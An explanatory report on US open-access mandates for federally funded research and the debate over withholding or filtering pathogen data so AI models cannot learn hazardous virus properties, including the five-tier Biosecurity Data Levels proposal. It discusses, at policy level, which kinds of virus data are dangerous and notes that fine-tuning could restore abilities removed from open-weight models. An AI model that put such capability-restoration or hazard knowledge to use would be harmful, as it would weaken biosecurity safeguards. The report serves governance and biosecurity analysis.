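# Open-data rules for federally funded science and the case for keeping hazardous data out of AI models

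## What the open-data rules require and how research data reaches AI models

The United States government funds a large share of the country's scientific research, and since 2013 it has pressed for the results to be free to read and reuse. A public-access mandate is a funder's rule that papers, and often the data behind them, must be freely available. Scientists, companies and ordinary readers use what these mandates release, as do developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, who need very large amounts of text and data for training.

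Some biosecurity researchers, who study how to prevent the accidental or deliberate spread of disease, argue that a small part of this material, mainly data on dangerous pathogens, should not reach AI models. Other scientists want federally funded data to stay open without new restrictions. A third group would publish as before and have AI developers remove the hazardous data before training.

### The FAIR principles

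Much of the vocabulary of data sharing comes from *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016), which proposed that research data be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Suppose a laboratory grows several thousand variants of baker's yeast, each with a small change in the gene for one enzyme, and records how fast each variant grows. The table of results is findable if it has a permanent identifier and a catalog entry, so that a search for yeast growth rates still turns it up in ten years. It is accessible if anyone who follows the identifier reaches either the file or clear instructions for requesting it. It is interoperable if it uses standard gene names and units, so that another laboratory can merge it with its own table. It is reusable if it comes with a license and a record of the strain and growing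 conditions.

The word "accessible" misleads people, because data can be FAIR and still sit behind access controls. The National Academies make this point in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), with examples from human genetics. The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, a federal repository, releases data about people only after a committee of federal employees approves a request. This is called controlled access, meaning release to approved users under stated terms. All of Us, a large health-research program of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), uses a trusted research environment, a secure computing system in which approved users analyze data without taking it away. It is also common for data to be open to everyone but not very FAIR, such as a scanned table that a laboratory posts on its home page with no identifier and no explanation of the columns.

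### The mandates

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the first government-wide instruction. In *Increasing Access to the Results of Federally Funded Scientific Research*, Holdren (2013) directed every agency that spent more than $100 million a year on research and development to draft a public-access plan within six months. Papers were to become free to read, with a guideline of twelve months after publication. Holdren set no release date for data, but agencies had to ensure that researchers wrote data management plans explaining either how the data would remain available or why long-term access could not be justified. Commercial reuse was part of the purpose from the start, and Holdren cited weather data, which the forecasting industry depends on, and genome sequences, which had led to many biotechnology products. Holdren also asked agencies to help prevent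 the unauthorized mass redistribution of papers.

Nine years later, OSTP moved to end the delay. In *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*, Nelson (2022) recommended that all agencies that fund research, however little they spend on it, make papers free at publication and update their policies accordingly by December 31, 2025. The data underlying a paper should by default become public at the same time. Nelson left agencies to develop their own timelines for data that never lead to a paper. A second set of policies, on author names, funding sources and permanent identifiers, is due by December 31, 2026. Both memoranda are addressed to agencies, so a university scientist has no duty under either until a funding agency writes that duty into the terms of a grant.

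The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019 as part of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, covers data that federal agencies hold. It requires agencies to keep a public inventory of their data and to publish the data by default in machine-readable form under an open license, subject to limits such as privacy and security. These duties took effect in mid-2019, but the Act set no release date for any particular dataset. The Act applies to a table that a government scientist compiles at a federal laboratory, but generally not to the yeast table of a university laboratory unless an agency takes it into its own holdings.

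NIH, the main federal funder of biomedical research, has turned the general aims into conditions of its grants. NIH (2020) announced its data policy in October 2020, and the policy took effect on January 25, 2023. It covers all research that NIH conducts or funds, even in part, if the work generates scientific data. It applies to awards of any size, whereas a 2003 predecessor applied only to large ones. Each grant application must include a data management and sharing plan that states what data the project will share, where, when and with what limits. Once NIH approves the plan, it becomes a term of the award, and NIH can terminate the award if the recipient ignores it. Shared data must be available by the time of the associated publication or the end of the award, whichever comes first.

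The data policy defines "scientific data" as recorded material good enough to validate and replicate findings, whether or not a paper is published. It excludes laboratory notebooks and preliminary analyses. NIH expects researchers to maximize "appropriate" sharing, with room for legal, ethical and technical limits. Many commenters had asked for a stronger commitment, but NIH declined to adopt a uniform requirement to share all data.

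Papers come under a separate policy. Under NIH's *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024), when a journal accepts a peer-reviewed article that results wholly or partly from NIH funding, the authors must submit the accepted manuscript to PubMed Central, NIH's free archive of biomedical literature. The manuscript becomes public on the day the journal publishes the article. NIH first set December 31, 2025 as the policy's starting date, then moved it up to July 1, 2025. The policy also covers articles from older grants. The UCSF Library notes that the data policy remains unchanged. Some data still becomes public with the paper, however, because an accepted manuscript includes its tables and supplemental material.

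### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Most agencies have at least written the plans or policies Nelson recommended. *Federal Research* (2026), a May report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that seven of the nine agencies it reviewed had issued updated plans or policies and that five fully met the 2022 guidance. The other two, the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, were still drafting theirs. The change of administration in 2025 did not reverse this trend. NIH's new leadership chose the agency's earlier starting date. According to SPARC, an organization that campaigns for open access, agencies presented their public-access work as a way of carrying out President Trump's May 2025 order on "gold standard science."

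The 2022 memorandum is less secure. In a statement accompanying a spending law in January 2026, Congress asked OSTP to report on the process of repealing the memorandum. The request is not binding, according to *OSTP to review potential “repeal” of Nelson Memo* by STM, a trade association of scientific publishers. STM also learned that the administration had concerns about the memorandum and was reviewing its options. The Biophysical Society wrote that rescission was already under way. Repeal would leave much of the NIH system in place, because the NIH data policy is two years older than the memorandum. A permanent provision of law has also required NIH-funded papers to go to PubMed Central since 2009, though the policy under that law allowed a delay of up to twelve months. Agencies whose policies rest mainly on the memorandum would be freer to loosen them.

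A proposed rule on federal grants could also make publication harder to fund. On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies and departments proposed to amend the government-wide grant requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Under the proposal, grantees could no longer charge journal publication fees to a grant unless a statute required the expense or the agency approved it in advance. The Biophysical Society sees a direct conflict with the open-access mandates, and the proposal certainly conflicts with Nelson's request that agencies let researchers budget for reasonable publication costs. GAO estimates that publishing fees could cost the government up to $1 billion a year.

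Grantees would still have to share their manuscripts and data, however. Depositing a manuscript in PubMed Central costs the author nothing, and NIH already refuses to reimburse publishers' fees for the deposit itself. The clause on publication costs also does not mention the cost of preparing and storing data. If the rule took effect as proposed, fewer grantees could pay to publish in open-access journals, but they would probably deposit about as many manuscripts and datasets in public repositories as they do now.

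The rule is stalled for now. Its proposed effective date was October 1, 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In mid-November the National Science Foundation dropped a plan to align its grantmaking with the proposal, as van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. A continuing resolution is blocking the rule, according to *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics. Continuing resolutions are stopgap spending laws that expire, so the block may not last.

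### From a grant to a training set

The yeast laboratory's grant application names the data it expects to produce and the repositories that will hold them. When a journal accepts the paper, the manuscript goes to PubMed Central. The data usually go to several other places: gene sequences to GenBank, raw output from sequencing machines to the Sequence Read Archive, any enzyme structures to the Protein Data Bank, and the table of growth rates to a general repository or the paper's supplement. A company that ran the same experiment with its own money would not have to deposit anything in a national repository.

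Both people and software can use these archives. NIH keeps PubMed Central articles in machine-readable formats to support text mining, the automated search of large bodies of text. The Sequence Read Archive holds more than 50 petabytes of raw sequence data, and the National Academies note that NIH has placed the data with commercial cloud providers, alongside computers that can process it. An AI developer can therefore collect material in bulk without dealing with the laboratories that produced it.

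For a general-purpose language model, the useful part is mostly the paper. Developers gather text from web pages, books, computer code and scientific archives, then remove duplicates and unreadable files. PubMed Central was among the largest components of The Pile, a training collection that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. The model is a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word fragment that might follow. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that did follow. (Formally, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct fragment.) After trillions of these corrections, the model can explain what the yeast paper found, although the paper is not stored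 in it as a file. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular task by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers.

Biological AI models train mainly on biological data such as genomes or proteins, so repositories matter more than papers for training them. In one common method, much like language pretraining, a model trains on millions of sequences and learns to predict missing or following letters of DNA or protein. From sequences alone, it learns which patterns occur in nature, but not directly what a given change does. The yeast table provides that information by pairing each version of the gene with a measured growth rate. Data that link a biological sequence to what it does are called functional data, and they are much scarcer than sequences because someone has to run an experiment to get them. A developer who fine-tunes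 a model on the table can predict growth rates for variants that no one has yet made.

After training, some developers keep the model's weights on their own servers and only let users send questions to the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, including by fine-tuning them on data the original developer never used.

### Dual use and the problem of recall

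Almost all the data that travels this route is harmless. The main worry is dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. It overlaps with gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Much gain-of-function research is routine, and the dispute is over work that makes pathogens more dangerous. Hazardous data are data that could materially help someone cause mass harm, either directly or through a model trained on them. The concern about models is newer, and it arises because a model that can generalize from a table of pathogen measurements might make considerable use of it even if an untrained reader could not.

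Hazardous data can be kept out of AI models at two main points. Researchers, funders, journals or governments can decline to release the data publicly (withholding), or a model's developer can remove released data from the training set (filtering). One proposal, the Biosecurity Data Levels, would guide decisions about withholding with a five-tier scale. Existing NIH controls offer only partial guidance. The National Academies observe that NIH's policies on genomic data mainly protect the privacy of human subjects and do not address biosafety problems that could arise from sharing bacterial or viral data.

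The people who wrote the mandates expected machines to handle the material. Wilkinson and colleagues particularly emphasized helping machines find and use data automatically, and Nelson asked for machine-readable papers. But they described human beneficiaries. NIH's public-access policy lists patients, families, healthcare providers and researchers, and the kind of text-mining program NIH had in mind returns passages for a person to read. A trained model, by contrast, passes on what it has learned to users who may never see the source, even if the source disappears.

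That makes mistakes hard to correct. When a journal retracts a paper, PubMed Central adds a banner and a watermark to warn later readers, but a model trained on the paper before the retraction carries no such warning. A repository can delete a dataset, but it cannot remove it from private training collections or from open-weight models that thousands of people have already downloaded. All of Us does not let researchers use its data to train or fine-tune outside models, for fear of losing control of the data. Most federally funded data have no such restriction, so a mandate meant to serve human readers also supplies AI models. An agency cannot take back data it has already made public, though it can release withheld data later.

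## The case for keeping federally funded data open

Supporters of keeping federally funded data open argue that withholding every doubtful dataset also does harm. This harm is harder to see, because it consists of experiments nobody ran and errors nobody caught. Supporters include open-science groups, scientific societies, virologists and, with reservations, the National Academies. Few of them were writing about AI and pathogens together, so some of their arguments apply to hazardous data much better than others.

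### Public money and public scrutiny

The simplest argument is that taxpayers who fund research should not have to pay again to see the publications and data. SPARC argued this in its *Response to House FY26 Report language* (2025), which likened public access to the deliverables in other government contracts. Heather Joseph, SPARC's executive director, made a similar case to a House subcommittee in *Open Access as a Solution to, Not a Cause of, Scientific Publishing Dysfunction* (2026). Joseph said the federal government spends more than $90 billion a year on research whose results could be public.

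In a December letter to OSTP, SPARC (2025) extended the argument to AI, asking for papers, data and code in machine-readable formats, on legal terms that allow anyone to reuse them, including for training models. Federal grant regulations already give agencies a permanent, royalty-free right to use copyrighted works made with their money for federal purposes, and to authorize others to do so. SPARC wants agencies to assert that right explicitly in their funding agreements, so that companies, students and independent researchers can build on the results.

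Neither Joseph's letter nor the one to OSTP mentions pathogens, and the argument that taxpayers should have access to research they paid for is weaker for pathogen data. Taxpayers also fund classified weapons research and the medical records in All of Us, and few expect access to either. Paying for research gives the public a claim to benefit from it. That is a good reason to object when a publisher charges for access, but less of a reason to object to a restriction meant to protect the same taxpayers.

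A second argument is that open data lets outsiders check the results. Joseph wrote that when researchers must publish their data and methods, others catch errors sooner and fraud is harder to sustain. The study Joseph cites is an audit of code sharing in survey-based social research, a field far from virology. The National Academies give a closer example from genetics. In 2007 NIH stopped applying the $500,000 threshold in its 2003 data-sharing policy to studies that search the genome for variants linked to disease. The Academies attribute the push for openness largely to fraudulent papers that prominent journals had published and nobody could reproduce.

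Errors in data matter more once models train on it, because they can spread to predictions about things nobody has measured. Controlled access would still allow some checking, since approved users can find mistakes. How much checking is lost depends on how many capable people the approval process turns away or discourages from applying.

### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The best evidence for open data in biology comes from protein structures. A protein is a chain of chemical units that folds into a particular shape, and working out the shape by experiment is slow. For decades, researchers put the structures they had worked out into the Protein Data Bank, where anyone could use them. Google DeepMind then trained AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of units, on structures for about 200,000 proteins. The work contributed to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.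 AlphaFold also drew on several public collections of sequences, and it is less accurate where data are sparse. According to *A practical guide to FAIR data management*, the proteins it predicts poorly are often ones with no known relatives, or highly variable ones such as antibodies.

AlphaFold's predictions also became open data. The public database of predicted structures grew from 300,000 entries in 2021 to more than 214 million, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*. The database's developers report in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* that its website has had about 4.5 million users.

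Economists have tried to estimate the value of this kind of sharing. *The economic impact of open science*, a review of such studies, cites an estimate that the Protein Data Bank saves researchers time worth $2.5 billion a year. The corresponding estimate for the European Bioinformatics Institute, which runs many open biological databases, is between £2.6 billion and £11 billion. The European range is based on users' reports in a survey with almost 5,000 responses, and the Protein Data Bank figure combines website traffic with estimates from earlier work on the European institute. The savings are probably large, but nobody knows their size to within a factor of two.

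The scientists who deposited protein structures decades ago could not have foreseen that the data would be used to train AlphaFold, which is a problem for any system that approves access one purpose at a time. Still, a company with Google's resources could probably have obtained permission to use a controlled database. The National Academies attribute the Protein Data Bank's usefulness to its being standardized and curated as well as public, and controlled data can also be standardized and curated.

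### Defenders need the same data

The first genome sequence of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, became public on January 10, 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying the structure of the virus's proteins and how it attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using these data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March, according to *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia. Both companies' vaccines carry genetic instructions for a viral protein, so their scientists could start designing from a sequence without waiting for a sample of the virus.

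Such data are also needed between pandemics. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that WHO considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting epidemics and tracking resistance to antimicrobial drugs. Epidemiologists also combine genomes with case records to infer when a disease entered a region, which the National Academies describe as a defensive use of AI. The Academies expect that training models to speed up the design of vaccines and treatments will require data from pathogen research. A vaccine maker could use measurements of which mutations help a virus evade antibodies to learn that its vaccine is about to fail, but someone could also use them to try to defeat the vaccine.

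The 2020 release of the virus's genome is the most persuasive case for openness, but it covers only part of the dispute. The virus was already spreading, so keeping its genome secret would have done little to hinder an attacker. Scientists in China had sequenced it, so no US mandate governed the release. A genome is also sequence data, while proposals to restrict data focus on functional data. Studies of how the virus enters cells produced functional data, and according to the blog post, controls on such data could have slowed the response, although the proposal it discusses allows exceptions during outbreaks.

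### Who gets through the gate

Controlled access favors people whose employers can handle the paperwork. Before researchers can use All of Us data, their institution must sign an agreement accepting responsibility for what its users do. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed, according to the National Academies. Each user must also take courses, pass an examination, accept a code of conduct and publish a description of every study. These conditions are reasonable for health records, but they shut out competent scientists at institutions where no one has heard of the program or there is no lawyer to read the agreement.

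The AlphaFold database has no such restriction, and *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports users in 190 countries and benefits for health research in Africa. Restricting pathogen data could be even more unfair, because a country that supplied samples from an outbreak might have to ask a foreign committee for the results.

Open data does not make laboratories equal, however. Anyone may use the raw sequences NIH has placed with cloud companies, but the National Academies point out that researchers need money for computing, and many also lack the training. A small laboratory may gain little from a petabyte of free data, but it gains more from finished products such as AlphaFold's predictions, which somebody could in principle build from restricted data and then release.

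### Vague limits deter harmless work

Virologists have the most direct experience of security rules, and their usual complaint is that the rules are unclear. In July 2026 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) criticized a new White House policy on high-risk life-sciences research. The policy distinguishes "dangerous" from "potential dangerous" gain-of-function research, and ASM found the distinction ambiguous. It also objected that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and some work now classed as "dangerous" fully complied with earlier guidance. Scientists who cannot tell how a project will be classified, and who could face a severe penalty for guessing wrong, have a good reason to choose another project.

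ASM supports oversight in principle, as do most of the virologists who have written on the subject. Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023) state their position in the title of their paper, *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*. *Virology under the Microscope*, published as the pandemic entered its fourth year, warned that redundant or cumbersome rules would weaken the response to the next one. *The Application of DNA Viruses to Biotechnology* gives an example of research that rules could unintentionally hinder, the study of viral vectors. These are viruses that scientists have adapted to deliver vaccines or genes, and they pose no reasonable risk to the public.

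There is some data on how much security rules hinder research. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States tightened its rules on "select agents," the pathogens and toxins it lists as dangerous. *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues, who counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. The figure fell from 17 to 3 for the anthrax bacterium and from 14 to 6 for Ebola virus. It also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

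The fall was steeper for the regulated pathogens, as one would expect if the rules were expensive. But funding for them rose sharply in the same years, the total number of papers also rose, and Dias and colleagues did not account for changes in the kind of research. The rules also governed physical samples, which need locks and guards. A data restriction would probably cost less per project, but it could affect many more scientists, because far more of them can analyze a dataset than can work with live anthrax.

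### What the National Academies recommend

Researchers have difficulty determining which features of the training data cause a neural network to make a given prediction. The National Academies therefore consider it infeasible to identify in advance the data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting, say, increased virulence, but leave it able to predict that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The main alternative is to remove large amounts of data, which the Academies think would hinder research. They recommend that agencies treat biological databases as strategic assets and pay for more public datasets in a form that AI developers can use.

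Instead of broad restrictions, the Academies propose an "if-then" strategy. The government would watch for new datasets as early signs of new capabilities and set thresholds that trigger a review. If clear links between viral sequences and virulence became known, for example, officials would test whether AI models could now predict or design virulence. A review could lead to measures to reduce the risk, so the strategy does not guarantee that data will stay open. Michael Imperiale, who co-chaired the committee and is one of Lowen's co-authors, said a risk-benefit assessment might help balance research needs against misuse (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*).

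The Academies found in March 2025 that no available AI tool could design a new virus, and that no known dataset could train one to do it. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the report, calls the shortage of data reassuring for that reason. But if missing data helps keep a dangerous capability out of reach, publishing it as advised would remove that protection, and monitoring would detect the problem only after the data was public. The Academies' findings are also 21 months old. On the technical point, the UK's AI Security Institute has since published contrary evidence in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), which found that filtering could be both effective and selective in protein models, though not necessarily durable.

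### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

Federal AI policy has strengthened the case for sharing by treating scientific data as an asset in competition with other countries. Under the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, grant reviewers would consider the impact of datasets from a researcher's earlier funded work. Federally funded researchers would have to disclose the "non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets" that AI models use in their research. The plan also includes quality standards for biological training data and a possible program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands. In line with the plan, the National Science Foundation has since started a program to build national data systems and chosen ten datasets for a shared AI research resource.

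The word "non-sensitive," which the plan does not define, leaves room to withhold pathogen data. The plan proposes secure computing environments at NSF and the Department of Energy for restricted federal data. Its biosecurity section focuses on a later step, DNA manufacturing, and would have suppliers screen orders and verify customers. The section also calls for evaluating AI models but proposes no limits on pathogen data.

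President Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform and train scientific models on federal datasets. Biotechnology is a priority field. The department had 120 days to select the first data and plan how to add datasets from federally funded research. Access must follow classification, privacy and intellectual property rules. Outside collaborators must also comply with export controls, and the department must vet users. The order does not mention pathogens. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, note that the order does not settle who can use the platform or how the vetting will work.

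SPARC cites the Genesis Mission as a reason to secure reuse rights for everyone. The order that launched the mission partly supports this, because it commits the government to the view that AI should be trained on publicly funded data. But the mission's platform is limited to vetted users, and the government can train models there on data it never publishes. A biosecurity researcher could reasonably cite the same order as a precedent for controlled access.

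### Average benefits and a narrow exception

The main objection to the case for openness is that open release could do more harm than good for a few datasets, even if most of the evidence for openness is right and the average benefit is large. The Protein Data Bank may well save $2.5 billion a year, but that is the value of the whole collection. For any one dataset, the benefit that open release adds beyond controlled access has to be weighed against the harm it adds.

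Even supporters of restrictions say most biological data should stay open. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues write that open access should continue "in almost all domains" and that governments should regularly reassess the narrow limits they propose. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) advises governments to be wary of barriers to data and seeks an exception only for a small part of newly created data. Pannu told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but objected to posting it where nobody can track who downloads it.

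Defenders of openness can reply that narrow categories of restricted data tend to widen. Officials will be blamed if they approve a release that later helps an attacker, but nobody can identify whose refusal delayed a vaccine, so refusing is safer for them. New findings also keep suggesting that related types of data might be dangerous, and it is easier to add a type to the list than to prove it safe. If the Academies are right that risky data is hard to define, a cautious agency will restrict a broad category from the start.

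This prediction about how agencies behave is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The policy ASM criticized concerns experiments, and ASM objects that the policy's definitions are already broad, not that a narrow rule grew. ASM also speaks for the scientists the policy restricts. The worry is strongest for a rule that describes the hazard in general terms and leaves officials to interpret it, and weaker for a short list of specific kinds of measurement that expires unless the government renews it.

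## The case for restricting a small share of biological data before release

Fordham law professor Doni Bloomfield, Johns Hopkins biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, and their colleagues made the most detailed case for a narrow exception to open release in two papers in February 2026. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, addresses governments and research funders, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* gives the technical details. They want scientists who create certain kinds of virus data to put them under controlled access from the start, before AI developers can copy them.

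### The Asilomar statement

The proposal grew out of a February 2025 meeting marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference. At the original conference in California, biologists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their conclusions shaped NIH's safety guidelines and the biosafety levels that laboratories still use to match precautions to risk. Participants in the 2025 meeting spent three months drafting and endorsing 27 statements, which the organizers called entreaties, rather than a single declaration, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explained beforehand that at least 30 participants would have to endorse each statement by name.

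Yana Bromberg, Michael Imperiale and Russ Altman led the AI statement, *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, which more than 100 researchers endorsed. The signatories expected AI to bring great benefits to biology but warned that it could also cause accidents and help people develop bioweapons. They listed tiered access, audits of AI systems and screening of DNA orders as possible safeguards, but acknowledged that many such safeguards do not yet exist or lack adequate evaluation. They also suggested a system of "data access levels," but said tiers would not be enough on their own.

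These researchers signed the statement before the five-tier scheme was proposed, so their signatures do not count as endorsements of it. They may not all have had datasets in mind, since Rice University describes the data access levels as a way of ranking AI models by risk. Pannu, Imperiale, Altman and Thomas Inglesby signed the statement and then co-wrote the *Science* paper, which presents its proposal as an expansion of the statement's call for data access controls. Pannu and Bloomfield also discussed these origins in a Lawfare interview, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). The signatures are good evidence that many people in the field favor some form of tiered access, but we cannot infer from them how many would draw the lines where Bloomfield and colleagues do.

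### Why control the data and not the models

The argument starts from the premise that a model's abilities depend on its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues cite early experiments in which two biological models performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left viral data out of training. They infer that data on viruses that infect people are probably important for training any model that could design a more dangerous virus.

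Their second premise is that the other ingredients are too widely available to control. Academic biologists share their models and code, other researchers modify them, and a single laboratory can train and run some of the smaller design tools. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu said that the benefits of this open culture had kept security measures for models from taking hold, and that the approach looked "pretty intractable." She and her colleagues therefore looked for something else to restrict.

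The proposed restrictions cover functional data because the experiments that produce it are expensive and require a laboratory and considerable skill. Pannu guesses that the strictest controls would affect "perhaps dozens or less" laboratories. A government can keep in touch with a few dozen laboratories much more easily than with everyone who can rent a powerful computer. An attacker who cannot get the data would have to repeat the experiments, and anyone able to do that needs an AI model less.

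This reasoning depends on who the attacker is. Pannu considers governments unlikely to want a pandemic virus, because they could not aim it and would have to secretly vaccinate their own populations first. Terrorist groups and individuals are more worrying. Data is usually posted for anonymous download today, so Pannu expects even minor barriers to make a difference. That seems right for an amateur or a small group, but a well-funded organization could produce the data itself.

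Data controls could also make it safer to share models. After a developer removes a dangerous ability from an open-weight model, someone might restore it by fine-tuning. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if the data needed to do this are hard to get, there is less reason to object to releasing the model. But a model trained on restricted data would need restrictions too. Pannu concedes that if someone could train a model on the most hazardous data and then publish it, the data controls would have achieved nothing.

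The third premise may become less true. Pannu expects laboratory robots to produce biological data more systematically and on a larger scale than people can. If anyone could cheaply hire an automated laboratory to measure thousands of virus variants, there would be many more places to watch and much less of a bottleneck. But data of that quality would probably be more useful for training AI models than most of what is now online, which is a reason to have rules in place before such laboratories are widely available.

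### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what a model could be expected to learn from them. In the table, "eukaryotes" are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open, with optional monitoring |
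| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | For virus families likely able to cause pandemics in animals: traits such as which species they infect, whether they can cross into new ones, how well they survive in the environment and whether they evade detection | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | For virus families likely to infect humans: transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical treatments or vaccines | Approval of each use |
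| BDL-4 | For virus families likely to cause human pandemics: transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion greater than in known natural strains | Pre-screening |

The main step is from BDL-1, which covers what viruses look like, to the higher levels, which cover what they do. Among those higher levels, the level rises with the danger the virus poses to people, and the top level covers changes that make a virus more dangerous than its natural form. The earlier table of yeast growth rates is functional data, but it would be BDL-0 because yeast is not a virus. A similar table of how well variants of a human virus evade the immune system would be BDL-3 or BDL-4.

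The BDL names deliberately resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers do not correspond, so an experiment in a maximum-containment laboratory does not automatically produce BDL-4 data.

Each level keeps the controls of the level below it and adds more. At BDL-1, users would need an account and would record the purpose of their work. The data provider would log each access, limit bulk downloads and watch for odd behavior, such as a surge in downloads shortly before someone leaves a job. BDL-2 would add an identity check, a physical security key and hidden watermarks that help trace a leaked copy to its source. At BDL-3, users would need approval for what they intend to do and would work inside a trusted research environment. BDL-4 would add facial recognition and a detailed record of where the data came from.

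Some of these tools are not ready. The authors acknowledge that watermarks may not survive editing, and that software for spotting suspicious users lacks good records of normal behavior and so raises false alarms. Keeping data hidden even while a researcher works with them "may be very difficult or impossible." But accounts, identity checks and approvals are familiar, and they would provide much of the protection against the amateurs and small groups that most concern Pannu.

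Health research offers a precedent. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia noted in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that the *Science* paper cites All of Us and OpenSAFELY, a British system for analyzing patient records, as evidence that tiered access is feasible and that scientists are used to it. Pannu said OpenSAFELY covers 95 percent of the UK population, and researchers send their code to the data without seeing a record. But these systems mostly support statistical analysis, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown the approach works for training large AI models.

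### How much data the scheme would restrict

BDL-0 is the default, so a dataset stays open unless it fits one of the listed categories, all of which concern viruses. Data on human cells, crops and bacteria would therefore remain unrestricted, even for bacteria that cause serious disease. This may be because, as Pannu explains, anthrax does not spread from person to person and antibiotics work against it, whereas a new pandemic virus could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine.

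The podcast's host suggested that BDL-0 might cover 99 percent of data. Pannu called this "a pretty good guess" but said no numbers supported it, because nobody tracks such datasets. The guess is plausible, since biological archives hold petabytes of data unrelated to viruses.

The share of all biological data that would be restricted is a poor measure of the burden on virologists, though. BDL-1 includes the genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect any animal, plant or fungus. A scientist who sequenced a new tomato virus would have to put its genome behind a login, whereas most such sequences are now open to everyone. That would be a small inconvenience for a university laboratory, but it would affect nearly all virologists. BDL-3 and BDL-4 are much narrower than BDL-1, and a government that wanted to begin cautiously could leave BDL-1 out.

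### What the authors concede

Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels "a vocabulary and set of hypotheses" and describe their examples of data types as preliminary. They want researchers to train models with and without particular datasets and measure the difference. They also want technical documents that turn the general definitions into objective rules, for example by naming virus families and setting minimum quantities of data.

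The scheme badly needs detailed rules. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize earlier dual-use policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which they consider too vague. Yet their own definitions of BDL-1 through BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something. Until someone writes those rules, a virologist reading the definitions would face much the same uncertainty that ASM complained about in the new White House policy.

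The authors give functional data the highest levels because they assume that cells and organisms are too complex for a model to predict from a genome alone how easily a virus spreads. But in a more serious concession, they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus reproduces) without functional data. They cite work from September 2025 in which King and colleagues used genome language models to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Six months earlier, the National Academies had found that no available AI tool could design a new virus.

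The authors write that the scheme "would require revision" if large models can generalize well enough from sequences, but they do not say what the revision would be. The obvious one, moving sequences to a higher level, would impose strict controls on a much larger group of scientists. It would also do little about the sequences already online, because the proposal covers only newly created data.

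Restricting only new data is sensible, since controls on a file that is already public mostly inconvenience honest users. But the scheme's value then depends on how much future data will add to what is public, and the proposal includes no estimate of this. The addition could be large for a property that nobody has yet measured systematically, and small for a virus that laboratories have studied intensively for years.

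They also admit that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise a laboratory abroad could post the same kind of measurements for anyone to download. Pannu hopes that China and the United States will see a common interest, because neither would be safe from a pandemic that a terrorist group started.

### Broader plans from RAND and Harvard

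In June 2025, before the BDL papers appeared, the policy research organization RAND published *Data and AI-Enabled Biological Design*, by Allison Berke and colleagues, on the risks of biological training data and the options for governing them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a later paper on which Berke was a lead author, cites it as a rare example of work on controlling data before AI developers get them. The RAND paper sorts data by what scientists measured, such as sequences, structures and functions, whereas the BDLs rank data by the harm a model might learn to do.

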